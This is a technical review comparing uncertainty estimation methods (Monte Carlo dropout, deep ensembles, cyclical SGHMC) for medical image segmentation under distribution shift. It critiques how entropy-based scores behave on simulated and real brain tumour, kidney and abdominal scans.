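In an earlier comparison, *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) tested Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and cyclical stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (cSGHMC) on scans that differed from the training data in four ways. The first two methods are missing from SUPER-Net's uncertainty curves. The researchers took 20 predictions per scan from each method and used predictive entropy to measure uncertainty. Their baseline was the entropy of a single network's one prediction.

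The comparison tests whether sampling networks that have reached different solutions improves uncertainty estimates. The weights that fit the training data well lie in several separate regions, called modes. Dropout produces variations on one trained network, so its predictions come from around a single mode. Networks with different random starting points should end up in different modes, but training 20 of them takes 20 times as much computation as training one. cSGHMC is designed to get the same variety from one training run.

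### Twenty networks from one run

Training moves a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on a few training scans. The learning rate sets the length of the steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which comes from physics, treats the weights as a particle rolling over a landscape whose height is the error:

new velocity = β × old velocity − step size × slope + random noise

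new weights = old weights + velocity

The factor β is slightly below 1 and acts as friction. Without the noise, this is a standard way to train a network, and the particle comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. The noise keeps it moving around the valley floor, so it passes through many sets of weights that fit the data well.

Noise alone rarely carries the particle into another valley. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, solve this by repeatedly raising the learning rate and lowering it again:

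learning rate at epoch t of a cycle = (α₀ / 2) × [cos(πt / L) + 1]

An epoch is one pass through the training data, α₀ is the starting learning rate and L is the cycle length in epochs. With α₀ = 0.1 and L = 50, the rate is 0.1 at the start, 0.05 halfway through and just under 0.01 at epoch 40. The large early steps move the weights out of their current low-loss region, and the small late steps let them settle in the next one.

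Javanbakhat and colleagues saved one network at the end of each training cycle. On the hippocampus scans, they trained for 1,200 epochs and discarded the first 200, which left 20 networks from 20 cycles of 50 epochs. Their ensemble required 20 separate runs of 1,000 epochs, about 17 times as much training.

### The four tests

For two of the tests, the researchers trained networks to outline the hippocampus on 210 MRI scans, then altered 25 test scans. In one test, they degraded the scans at seven strengths. They describe the corruption as Gaussian noise in the setup but as blur in the figures and results, where they give its strength in pixels, so it was probably blur. This matters because noise and blur would push the first-layer variance of a network like SUPER-Net in opposite directions. In the other test, they rotated the same scans in steps of 10 degrees. Rotation removes almost no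 information, and if the networks were trained on rotated copies, as is common, many of these scans would resemble their training data.

The change from CT to MRI is a natural shift. Networks trained on 180 abdominal CT scans outlined 15 organs on MRI scans, where an organ's brightness relative to its neighbours can be quite different. In the last test, networks trained on 200 kidney CT scans segmented 59 others in which the researchers had set randomly placed rectangles to zero. Where a rectangle covers part of a kidney, the reference mask still marks that part as kidney, although it is not visible in the image.

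| Shift | Entropy on shifted scans | Calibration on shifted scans | Dice on shifted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | High for cSGHMC and dropout, low for the ensemble and single network (at 6 pixels) | Dropout best under severe blur | cSGHMC fell most |
| Rotation | Highest for cSGHMC, very low for the ensemble (at 30°) | cSGHMC best, ensemble worse than dropout | cSGHMC lower beyond 50° |
| CT to MRI | Low for all, slightly higher for cSGHMC and the ensemble | Poor for all, ensemble slightly best | Fell for all |
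| Blanked rectangles | cSGHMC, then ensemble, single network, dropout | cSGHMC best by far | cSGHMC best |

The ensemble remained confident, with low entropy, even as blur and rotation made its masks worse. This is surprising because ensembles had done best under distribution shift in the image classification study by Ovadia and colleagues. Dropout had high entropy under blur but was less uncertain than even the single network on the blanked kidney scans.

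The choice of dropout rate may explain part of that failure. The kidney networks were trained with a rate of 0.2, but the researchers lowered it to 0.05 for sampling, which makes the 20 predictions more alike. They chose the rate by Dice on clean test scans, where 0.05 scored 0.936 and 0.1 scored 0.935. A hospital might accept a Dice score 0.001 lower if the uncertainty estimate became more responsive.

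No method gave high entropy when networks trained on CT were given MRI scans, which is probably the most worrying of the four results. A network can confidently label an unfamiliar organ as background, so the entropy there stays low. Separate detectors for the wrong type of scan are one possible solution.

Good calibration on clean scans did not carry over either. cSGHMC had the best ECE on abdominal CT, 0.0016, but on MRI its ECE was 0.059, slightly worse than the ensemble's 0.056 and dropout's 0.058. Dropout had the best ECE on clean kidney scans, 0.0001, but this rose to 0.029 on the blanked ones. Javanbakhat and colleagues describe cSGHMC as still well calibrated on the blanked scans. Its ECE of 0.0034 was far lower than the others', but 24 times its value on clean scans. The ECE values are probably this small because easy background voxels dominate the average.

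cSGHMC responded most consistently, with the highest or nearly the highest entropy in every test. It paid for this in accuracy. On clean scans its Dice was 0.87 against the ensemble's 0.89 for the hippocampus, 0.83 against 0.88 for the abdominal organs and 0.91 against 0.93 for the kidneys.

### Were the ensemble's networks too alike?

Javanbakhat and colleagues attribute the ensemble's false confidence to a lack of diversity, since entropy cannot reveal a confident mistake that all 20 networks share. To check this, they took six networks from each method and correlated the class probabilities of every pair. The ensemble's predictions were strongly correlated on all three datasets, and cSGHMC's were the least correlated.

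Similarity between the ensemble's networks may explain the results for blur and rotation, but not the rest. The networks were also strongly correlated on the kidney and abdominal data, yet there the ensemble had higher entropy than dropout.

Correlation over a whole scan can also miss important differences between networks. Suppose two networks agree with full confidence on 900 background voxels and 90 organ voxels but give opposite labels to the remaining 10. Their correlation is 0.94, even though they disagree on all the voxels where either could be wrong. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Tourais and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by comparing networks only on voxels that the averaged prediction got wrong. On heart MRI, they found that an ensemble of 15 networks was more diverse than dropout, and that a cyclical method much like cSGHMC was more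 diverse still.

That study supports the case for cycles but not the claim that ensembles lack diversity in general. Zhao and colleagues also tested on quantitative MRI, which differs strongly in contrast from the training scans. For the cavity of the left ventricle, the AUROC for detecting failed masks was 0.94 with the ensemble, 0.93 with the cyclical method and 0.62 with dropout. The single network scored 0.22, far below guessing, so its failed masks usually had higher confidence than its good ones. The scans came from only eight healthy people.

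More recent evidence shows that different networks often do fail on the same scans. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, express this as an effective size:

effective size = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

Here M is the number of networks and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. Five networks have an effective size of 5 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Choi and colleagues trained five networks to outline the optic cup in photographs of the retina, using nnU-Net, a widely used system that configures itself for each dataset. They counted roughly the worst third of the masks as failures and found an effective size of 1.26, which implies a ρ of about 0.74. Three models from two released systems had similarly low effective sizes, 1.07 on CT and 1.27 on MRI, on scans from the abdominal collection that Javanbakhat and colleagues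 used.

These five nnU-Net networks had trained on different subsets of the data, which one might expect to make them less alike. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) compared such groups with true deep ensembles, whose networks all train on the same data. Under shift, the two differed modestly, and neither was consistently better.

Still, networks that fail on the same scan may make different errors within it. If five bad masks disagreed with each other, that disagreement would be a useful warning. Disagreement may also rise when entropy barely does, as *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* found for brain tumours under blur. Javanbakhat and colleagues reported only total entropy, which doesn't measure disagreement separately.

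Differences in training also weaken the comparison as a test of diversity. On the hippocampus data, cSGHMC started each cycle at a learning rate of 0.1, while the ensemble's networks trained at a fixed rate of 0.00001. A better-tuned ensemble might have behaved differently. Some of cSGHMC's diversity may also come from its networks being weaker, since networks that make more errors can disagree in more places. Zhao and colleagues found that too much added noise made their networks more diverse but lowered Dice.

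### An average that needs the right answer

Javanbakhat and colleagues computed one uncertainty value per scan by averaging the entropy over true positives (organ voxels the network found), false positives (voxels it wrongly marked as organ) and false negatives (organ voxels it missed). They left out correctly labelled background because it would dominate the average.

This is reasonable in a laboratory, but the average requires the reference mask. Without it, a clinic can see which voxels the network marked as organ but can't tell the organ voxels it missed from true background. If a network finds 80 voxels of an organ with an entropy of 0.2 and misses 20 with an entropy of 0.9, the average is 0.34, but the clinic can average only over the 80 marked voxels and gets 0.2. Javanbakhat and colleagues suggest that practitioners set a threshold on uncertainty and decline to use the model above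 it, but practitioners would need a different score to do so.

Uncertainty also works less well on the missed voxels. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (Biswas, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five nnU-Net networks on cancer scans and likewise left out correctly classified background. Disagreement between the networks was better at identifying false positives than missed tumour.

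Zhao and colleagues offer a score that a clinic could compute. It imitates Dice by using the entropy H, between 0 and 1, as an estimate of how much of the mask is wrong:

confidence = 2A / (2A + B + C)

A is the sum of 1 − H over the predicted organ, B is the sum of H over the predicted organ, and C is the sum of H everywhere else. With 100 predicted voxels at an entropy of 0.1 and 50 nearby voxels at 0.4, A is 90, B is 10 and C is 20, so the confidence is 0.86. But if the model confidently misses part of the organ, that part adds almost nothing to C, so the score cannot detect every silent failure.

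Averaging entropy over wrong voxels and correct organ voxels together also gives higher values to networks with worse masks. For example, suppose two networks both have an entropy of 0.1 on correct voxels and 0.6 on wrong ones. If 10 of the first network's 100 scored voxels are wrong, its average is 0.15. If 40 of the second's are wrong, its average is 0.30. The second network appears twice as responsive, although its uncertainty is no better at separating right from wrong. This could account for some of cSGHMC's lead under blur, where its Dice fell most, but it cannot explain the result on blanked kidney scans, where cSGHMC had both the highest entropy and the best masks.

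### Is higher entropy better?

Javanbakhat and colleagues compare the methods by how high their entropy is on shifted scans. A network that gave every voxel a probability of 0.5 would rank first in every such comparison, because its entropy would be at the maximum on blurred, rotated and blanked scans and on MRI. But its entropy would be just as high on clean scans, so the network would be useless.

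In their own results, higher entropy did not always come with better probabilities. On the blanked kidney scans, dropout had lower entropy than the single network but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.041. Under blur, the ensemble had much lower entropy than cSGHMC, but the two had almost the same Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. The calibration scores may cover more background than the entropy averages do, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, lower entropy alone is weak evidence that the ensemble's estimates are much worse.

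In *QU-BraTS*, Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2021) designed a score for brain tumour segmentation that penalises networks for being uncertain everywhere. They remove the most uncertain voxels, using many different thresholds. The score is the average of three measures, each averaged over the thresholds: Dice on the remaining voxels, the share of correct tumour voxels kept, and the share of correct background voxels kept. A network that is maximally uncertain everywhere keeps no voxels, so both shares are zero and it can score at most 1/3.

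The penalty creates the opposite problem, because it can reward a network that marks every voxel as certain. Such a network keeps every voxel, so with a Dice of 0.8 it scores (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.93. One team in the 2020 challenge improved its score by marking all predicted tumour as certain.

AUROC measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above correct ones, so a constant uncertainty map scores 0.5 whether the constant is high or low. Maganti measured it on retinal photographs with added noise and blur. As the corruption went from none to mild to strong, Dice fell from 0.764 to 0.517 to 0.186. The AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.648 under mild corruption and was 0.655 under strong corruption, so uncertainty was still somewhat useful for finding errors even when the masks were useless. Maganti recommends that hospitals monitor both the average uncertainty and this AUROC, which they would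 measure on a small set of scans with reference masks.

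## Eight image corruptions on simulated brain tumour scans

In a July 2026 study of simulated brain tumours, Pranav and Manisha Kaliaperumal measured how well an uncertainty score detected failed segmentations under each kind of image corruption. Under moderate noise, the score separated failed masks from good ones with an AUROC of 0.843. Under blur, it did much worse than guessing, possibly because it depends on tumour size.

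### The simulated patients

A simulator generated all 60 patients. It builds a head out of skull, fluid, grey matter and white matter, and deforms the boundaries to vary the anatomy. In 49 patients it adds a tumour with three nested parts: a dead core, a rim that takes up contrast agent, and swollen tissue around both. It then computes how the head would look in four common types of MRI, with some sensor noise and variation in contrast.

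The Kaliaperumals cut these volumes into 2,400 slices of 128 × 128 pixels. They trained two small networks on slices from 42 patients and tested them on 400 slices from 10 others. Each network has about 1.1 million weights, and training took 11 minutes on an ordinary processor. One is a plain U-Net, and the other is an Attention U-Net, which also learns to weaken features from irrelevant parts of the image before passing them to its later layers.

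They estimated uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout, with 30 passes and a dropout probability of 0.1 in the deeper layers. They computed predictive entropy at every pixel and averaged it over the whole slice, including the background, to get one score per slice.

### Five levels of damage

The five severity levels come from ImageNet-C, a public set of corrupted photographs for testing image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to the same photographs at five severities each, which gave 75 versions of the test set. They varied the severity because noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. A fixed list of corruptions also makes it harder for researchers to pick the ones that favour their own method. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these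 corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

Snow, frost and fog have no place in an MRI scanner, so the Kaliaperumals chose eight corruptions with a clinical counterpart:

| Corruption | Fault it imitates | Mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Heat noise in the sensor | Standard deviation 0.15 to 1.40 |
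| Motion blur | Patient moving | Smear of 3 to 13 pixels |
| Defocus blur | Uneven magnetic field | Blur width 0.7 to 2.6 pixels |
| Low resolution | Accelerated scanning | Resolution cut by a factor of 1.5 to 6 |
| Contrast shift | Differing scan protocols | Brightness raised to the power 0.8 to 0.22 |
| Brightness shift | Sensitivity of the receiver coil | 0.3 to 2.5 added to every pixel |
| Occlusion | Signal loss, for example near metal implants | 4 to 14 blank patches of 12 to 30 pixels |
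| JPEG compression | Transfer through the hospital's image archive | Quality 70 to 5 |

Contrast shift is the least intuitive of these corruptions. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the strongest setting moves two tissues at 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.86 and 0.98, shrinking the difference between them to less than a third of its original size.

Some of the corruptions only loosely imitate MRI artefacts. Unlike a camera, which records the whole picture at once, an MRI scanner assembles its image from measurements spread over time, so a moving patient can leave ghost copies of the anatomy as well as blur. The brightness corruption adds the same amount everywhere, whereas a receiver coil brightens the tissue nearest to it. *MID* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor segmentation quality without reference masks, uses corruptions closer to the physics of MRI. It applies ghosting, random motion and Rician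 noise, the kind found in ordinary MRI images, to prostate scans at three severity levels each.

The Kaliaperumals defined severity 3 as moderate clinical degradation and severity 5 as damage that a clinic would rarely see. Corruptions at the same severity can still differ greatly in how much they harm segmentation. At severity 3, Attention U-Net's Dice for the whole tumour was 0.988 under JPEG compression and 0.241 under contrast shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for such differences by dividing a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption.

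### Which prediction the uncertainty belongs to

Attention U-Net scored a Dice of 0.990 on clean slices. As noise increased from severity 1 to 5, the score fell to 0.989, 0.986, 0.486, 0.193 and 0.089, with about half of it lost between severities 2 and 3. The network's tolerance of mild noise is not very surprising, because the simulator had already added some noise to the training scans, so severities 1 and 2 may hardly be out-of-distribution.

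The study reports mask quality at all five severities but uncertainty only at severity 3, so it gives no evidence on whether entropy would flag the masks with a Dice of 0.089, the ones a hospital would most want to catch.

The uncertainty analysis also concerns different predictions from the ones that collapsed. The 0.486 comes from a single run with dropout switched off, on all 400 test slices. For the uncertainty analysis, the Kaliaperumals averaged the 30 dropout passes and scored the averaged prediction on 120 slices that contain tumour:

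| Corruption at severity 3 | Dice, single run, 400 slices | Dice, averaged passes, 120 tumour slices | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.982 | No failures |
| Contrast shift | 0.241 | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.486 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Occlusion | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.962 | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.109 |
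| Brightness shift | 0.987 | 0.981 | No failures |
| JPEG compression | 0.988 | 0.980 | No failures |

Under noise, the averaged prediction scored 0.911. The Kaliaperumals attribute this to the averaging, which steadies predictions that noise has made erratic. That may be part of the reason, but the slices differ too. About half of the slices in the cohort contain no tumour. On those, by the usual convention, an empty mask has a Dice score of 1 and a mask with even one stray pixel scores 0.

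Even if averaging had no effect and the single run also scored 0.911 on slices with tumour, its overall score would still drop to 0.486 if 47% of the test slices contained tumour, as in the cohort, and noise produced stray pixels on nine out of ten tumour-free slices. Only a comparison on the same slices could separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, the AUROC of 0.843 was measured on mostly good masks, so it does not show that entropy would have detected the failures that lowered the overall score to 0.486.

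### An AUROC below 0.5

The Kaliaperumals count a slice as failed if its Dice score is below 0.65. They compute the AUROC separately for each corruption at each severity, because pooling lightly and heavily corrupted slices could inflate it.

An AUROC of 0.109 means that a failed slice has higher entropy than a successful one only about 11% of the time. A hospital that sent its highest-entropy slices to a radiologist would catch fewer bad masks than if it chose slices at random.

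A hospital could not rely on reversing the ranking, because it does not know in advance which kind of damage its next scan will have. In principle, a score this far below 0.5 contains information, since reversing the ranking would turn 0.109 into 0.891. But under contrast shift, the reversed ranking would score 0.008.

The Kaliaperumals caution that the milder corruptions produced too few failures for a reliable AUROC, and the averages support this. With a mean Dice of 0.948 on 120 slices, at most 17 slices can have failed under motion blur or defocus blur, even if every other slice was perfect. The true number is probably much smaller. If only one slice failed, the AUROC would be the share of good slices with lower entropy than that one. Motion blur, defocus blur and low resolution also all remove fine detail from the same slices, so segmentation may have failed on the same few tumours each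 time. If so, the three low AUROCs are much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The correlation between entropy and error uses all 120 slices and doesn't depend on the number of failures. It was −0.10 for motion blur, −0.14 for low resolution and −0.16 for defocus blur. Even with 120 independent slices, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.18 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and these slices are not independent because they come from at most ten patients. The results suggest that mean entropy carried little or no information about error for blur. They are only weak evidence that higher entropy went with lower error.

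The correlation of −0.29 for occlusion is harder to dismiss, because the mean Dice was 0.793, which leaves room for many more failures. The Kaliaperumals suggest that entropy responds to changes in brightness across the whole image and is less dependable for local damage. A blank patch can also hide the tumour and its edge, and the network may then label the area as background with full confidence. Dropout had a similar weakness on the kidney scans that Javanbakhat and colleagues blanked out.

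Even the success under noise was moderate. The correlation between entropy and error was 0.53, so entropy accounts for about 28% of the variation in error between slices. The correlation for the plain U-Net was 0.88.

The study also reports that handing the most uncertain quarter of the slices to a radiologist raises Dice on the rest from 0.990 to 0.994. But these are clean slices, and none of the 120 clean slices in the uncertainty analysis had failed, so the radiologist would be reviewing a quarter of the workload with hardly any failures to find.

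### Small tumours have short edges

Tumour size might explain the low values, though the Kaliaperumals neither propose nor test this. Entropy tends to be high along the edge of a tumour, and a larger tumour has a longer edge, so it adds more entropy to the slice regardless of the mask's accuracy.

Take two round tumours with radii of 5 and 20 pixels, and suppose that the network draws each one a single pixel too small. The area of a disc is proportional to the square of its radius, so

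Dice for the small tumour = 2 × 4² / (4² + 5²) = 32/41 ≈ 0.78

Dice for the large tumour = 2 × 19² / (19² + 20²) = 722/761 ≈ 0.95

The same one-pixel mistake makes the small tumour's mask much worse than the large one's. Suppose the entropy is 0.5 bits within one pixel of the true edge and zero everywhere else. This band covers about 63 pixels around the small tumour and 251 around the large one. Averaged over the 16,384 pixels of a slice, the entropy is 0.0019 bits for the small tumour and 0.0077 for the large one. The small tumour's mask therefore looks more certain, with a quarter of the mean entropy, even though it is worse.

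With masks two pixels too small, the Dice score is 0.53 for the small tumour and 0.90 for the large one, so the small tumour now counts as a failure by the Kaliaperumals' definition and the large one as a success. If most failures under blur are small tumours with slightly misplaced edges, we would expect an AUROC well below 0.5 even if the entropy at each pixel is sensible.

The explanation fits the pattern of results fairly well. Blur and low resolution mainly affect edges. Under contrast shift and heavy noise, the network may become uncertain over large areas, which would outweigh the edge's contribution. But the example assumes that all the entropy is at the edge, and on the one slice for which the Kaliaperumals report the comparison, entropy was only 1.8 times as high at the edge as inside the tumour. Entropy inside the tumour would strengthen the effect, because a tumour's area grows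 even faster with size than the length of its edge does. Entropy in the background would weaken it, because all slices have a similar amount of background. Computing the AUROC among tumours of similar size would test the explanation, and a rise back above 0.5 would show that size was the problem.

Other researchers have found parts of this mechanism in real scans. Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020), in *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, point out that uncertainty at the boundary is mainly proportional to the size of the segmentation and so biases average uncertainty. On 160 BraTS patients, they counted a mask as failed if its Dice was below the average agreement between human raters. Mean uncertainty detected these failures about as well as guessing, and its AUROC was below 0.5 for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast agent.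 Those scans had no added corruption, so the problem is not limited to blur or simulated patients.

Kahl and colleagues observed directly on lung nodules that the summed uncertainty of an image rose with the size of the predicted nodule. The relationship disappeared once they divided the sum by that size. For slices with a fixed number of pixels, the mean uncertainty is the sum divided by a constant, so it has the same bias.

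Size can also make the mean look better than it is. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared ways of condensing an uncertainty map into a single score across ten datasets. The plain mean ranked lowest for detecting failures. For detecting unfamiliar images, it was close to guessing in six of ten settings, but it excelled at telling malignant lung nodules from the benign ones in the training data. Malignant nodules are larger, so a score that partly measures size will pick them out even if their unfamiliarity does not make the network more uncertain. Some alternatives to the plain mean correct for size.

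### Monte Carlo dropout on real tumours

In *Confidence is Not Reliability* (June 2026), Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to scans of real brain tumours, without adding any corruption. They tested two three-dimensional networks on 126 BraTS patients, with 20 passes and a dropout probability of 0.2. They added dropout to SegResNet, a strong pretrained network, only at test time, and trained UNet-Res themselves with dropout in place.

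Averaging the passes changed Dice by less than 0.01 for both networks. This is some reason to doubt that averaging alone raised the result on simulated scans from 0.486 to 0.911, although it could help more on noisy scans than on clean ones.

Misclassified voxels almost always had higher entropy than correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 0.977 for SegResNet and 0.975 for UNet-Res. Easy background voxels probably account for most of this separation, since 98.5% of voxels in these scans had a tumour probability below 0.05. Wong and colleagues note that the imbalance may inflate the AUROC.

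In a test that excluded the easy voxels, uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with error. Saumya B (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, ran 50 dropout passes on 3,064 MRI images from 233 brain tumour patients. Over whole images, the variance of the passes had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.38 with error. Among pixels on the predicted tumour boundary, the correlation was between 0 and 0.05. Dropout variance could help to locate the boundary but gave almost no indication of where it was wrong. The geometric explanation, which treats entropy as a marker of edges, also predicts this result.

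Wong and colleagues found the most serious problem in the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast agent and that doctors use to judge whether treatment is working. UNet-Res had a Dice of only 0.714 there, against 0.918 for SegResNet, but its mean entropy was also lower, at 0.054 against 0.336. Its entropy was as low for patients whose enhancing tumour it segmented badly, with a Dice below 0.6, as for patients whose masks were good. The voxel AUROC of 0.975 did not reveal these silent failures.

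They also report an expected calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, which is hard to believe. The error is calculated only over voxels that are truly tumour or that the network gave a probability above 0.1. An error that large would mean the network was confidently wrong on nearly all of these voxels, and such a network could not reach a Dice of 0.714. There may be a mistake in the calculation, so the low entropy on bad masks is better evidence of overconfidence.

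SegResNet's entropy was more useful for whole patients. Wong and colleagues sorted the patients into four groups by entropy, and median Dice for the whole tumour fell from 0.925 in the most certain group to 0.835 in the least certain. Higher entropy therefore went with lower Dice, unlike in the simulated slices under blur. They seem to have averaged entropy over the tumour region, which may explain the difference. SegResNet's mean of 0.296 is too high for an average that includes so much low-entropy background.

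Averaging over the predicted tumour reverses the size effect. In the two-disc example, the outermost ring of pixels makes up 44% of the small mask and 10% of the large one, so the small mask, which is the worse one, gets the higher average uncertainty. This is useful for a hospital, but part of the success could come from mask size rather than sensitivity to mistakes.

### What simulated anatomy can and cannot show

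A simulator places the tumour before it draws the scan, so the reference mask is exact. Real scans have no exact mask. In *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark (BRATS)* (2014), human raters who outlined parts of the same tumours agreed with each other only to a Dice of 0.74 to 0.85. A segmentation that differs from an expert's mask by a pixel or two may therefore not be wrong, whereas the same difference in the simulated slices is certainly an error.

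Some studies of corrupted scans don't use a reference segmentation. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) compares the mask a network draws on a corrupted scan with the mask it draws on the clean one. The paper acknowledges that this measures stability. A network that misses the same half of the tumour both times gets a perfect score. Simulated tumours provide a reference, so one can measure accuracy instead.

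The AUROCs of 0.843 and 0.109 should not be assumed to hold in a hospital. A Dice of 0.990 is far above the agreement between human raters, and the Kaliaperumals accept that their simulated tumours are easier than real ones. *Multimodal Brain-Tumor Segmentation Based on Dirichlet Process Mixture Model* compared real and synthetic scans and found that real tumours tend to have blurrier edges. Its method also did better on the synthetic scans. Blurrier edges would change how much entropy a network produces along the boundary and how many masks fail. Both AUROCs depend on these things, and on the mix of tumour sizes that the simulator generates.

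The simulator also cannot produce features that nobody programmed into it. Real scans can show bleeding, surgical cavities, unusual tumours and the peculiarities of individual scanners, so the Kaliaperumals plan to repeat the tests on real BraTS scans.

Simulated patients may be better for questions about mechanism, though, because they allow the same tumour to appear in the same head at two sizes, which no collection of real scans offers. A researcher could give the tumour a radius of 5 pixels and then 20, apply the same blur, and see whether the smaller one gets the worse mask and the lower entropy.

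## Real brain tumour scans: one network's confidence against an ensemble's disagreement

In August 2026, Shet, Liang and Zhang applied graded corruptions to scans of real patients. Their *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* compares one network's uncertainty about its own output with the disagreement among three networks on the same scans. As the images got worse, the single network's average uncertainty barely changed, while the average disagreement rose by up to 31%. They conclude that disagreement is the more sensitive sign of a degraded scan. That may be right on average, but a doctor needs a sign that is reliable for an individual patient's scan.

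### Three networks and 271 patients

The BraTS-GoAT challenge tests whether segmentation networks generalise across types of brain tumour. It supplies 1,351 labelled cases with four MRI sequences each. Entrants outline three nested regions: the enhancing tumour, the tumour core (which adds dead and other non-enhancing tissue) and the whole tumour (which adds the swelling around it).

Shet and colleagues used nnU-Net, the self-configuring system. They set aside 271 cases and trained three networks on the other 1,080, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each network took about 29 hours to train on a data-centre graphics processor, so they stopped at three. Their baseline was a single network trained on the same 1,080 cases.

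If P is the probability that a voxel belongs to the tumour, then

uncertainty of one network = 1 − max(P, 1 − P)

disagreement = [(P₁ − P̄)² + (P₂ − P̄)² + (P₃ − P̄)²] / 3

where P̄ is the mean of the three networks' probabilities. If they give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the disagreement is only 0.0067, while the uncertainty of the network that gives 0.9 is 0.1. Because disagreement is so small in absolute terms, the study reports percentage changes.

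### Scoring uncertainty on brain tumours

The earlier QU-BraTS competition showed how hard it is to score uncertainty estimates fairly. In 2020, it ranked the uncertainty maps of 14 teams on 166 patients. Its score combined Dice on the more certain voxels with penalties for discarding correct voxels as uncertain.

One team defined uncertainty as one minus the probability of tumour. A voxel with a tumour probability of 0.01 then has an uncertainty of 0.99, although the network gives it a 99% probability of being healthy. Mehta and colleagues, who organised the competition, found that this team would have come second if only Dice on the remaining voxels had counted. With the penalties, it came seventh. The team that marked all its predicted tumour as certain won. In one patient, its network wrongly predicted tumour in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, and its uncertainty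 map did not mark the error as uncertain.

Each team also used its own segmentation network, so the ranking reflected the quality of the masks as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Mehta and colleagues separately tested six uncertainty methods on one network design and found that none was clearly best.

Shet and colleagues kept the design and the training cases fixed. They measured uncertainty with ECE and AUROC, calculated separately for each patient and only near the tumour. For each region, they included every voxel in either the reference or the predicted mask, plus a two-voxel margin. This keeps easy background from hiding errors at the tumour's edge. The single network's ECE was 0.070 to 0.080, depending on the region. Jungo and colleagues, who scored the whole brain, got 0.003 to 0.011 with their plain network. The added background probably explains much of that gap,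 but it may not explain all of it because the networks also differ.

A hospital would have no reference mask, so it would have to work from the predicted one. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of summarising an uncertainty map: over the whole brain, over the predicted tumour, over the predicted tumour plus a margin, and with weights that depend on distance from the predicted tumour. They also compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a combination of the two, and none of the three was consistently best across tasks and measures.

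### Why the damage came before normalisation

Ordinary MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so nnU-Net first normalises each image by subtracting the mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If a scanner doubles every value, the mean and standard deviation double too, and the network receives the same input.

Shet and colleagues corrupted the images before normalising them, just as a scanner's faults affect an image before normalisation in a hospital. If they had corrupted the images after normalisation, even a harmless change in overall brightness would have reached the network, and the test would have measured a weakness that the complete system doesn't have.

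Normalisation does not fully undo any of their four corruptions. A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across the image, which MRI scanners produce when their radio field is uneven. Suppose two tissues have brightness 100 and 300, and the field multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. Both now have brightness 150, and subtracting or dividing by the same number across the whole image cannot make them differ again. Gamma changes raise brightness to a power, as the contrast shift on the simulated scans did. The other two corruptions were noise and blur.

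How unfamiliar was all this to the network? nnU-Net randomly corrupts its own training images, and *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), which describes the system, lists the default settings:

| Corruption | Strength in the test | Strength in nnU-Net's default training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (relative to the spread of brightness) | 0.05 to 0.20 | Up to about 0.32 |
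| Blur (width in voxels) | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Gamma (exponent) | 0.8 and 1.25 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Bias field (peak change in brightness) | 30% to 80% | Not included |

Shet and colleagues used the standard training procedure, so the bias field was the only kind of damage not already present in training. This probably explains why noise and gamma changes barely affected Dice. Because those changes were hardly out-of-distribution, they are also poor tests of whether uncertainty responds to unfamiliar inputs.

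Blur is a partial exception. The default procedure selects about one training example in five for blurring, then blurs each of its four MRI sequences with a probability of one half. It blurs all four in only about 1.3% of examples (0.2 × 0.5⁴). In the test, Shet and colleagues blurred all four every time.

### The clean result and the shifted one

On clean scans, the ensemble was slightly better than the single network. It improved Dice by 0.003 to 0.007, ECE by about 0.01 and the AUROC for finding wrong voxels by 0.004 to 0.009. But for the tumour core, the trimmed distance between the predicted and reference outlines increased from 3.14 to 4.27 mm. Tripling the training computation for these gains would be hard to justify.

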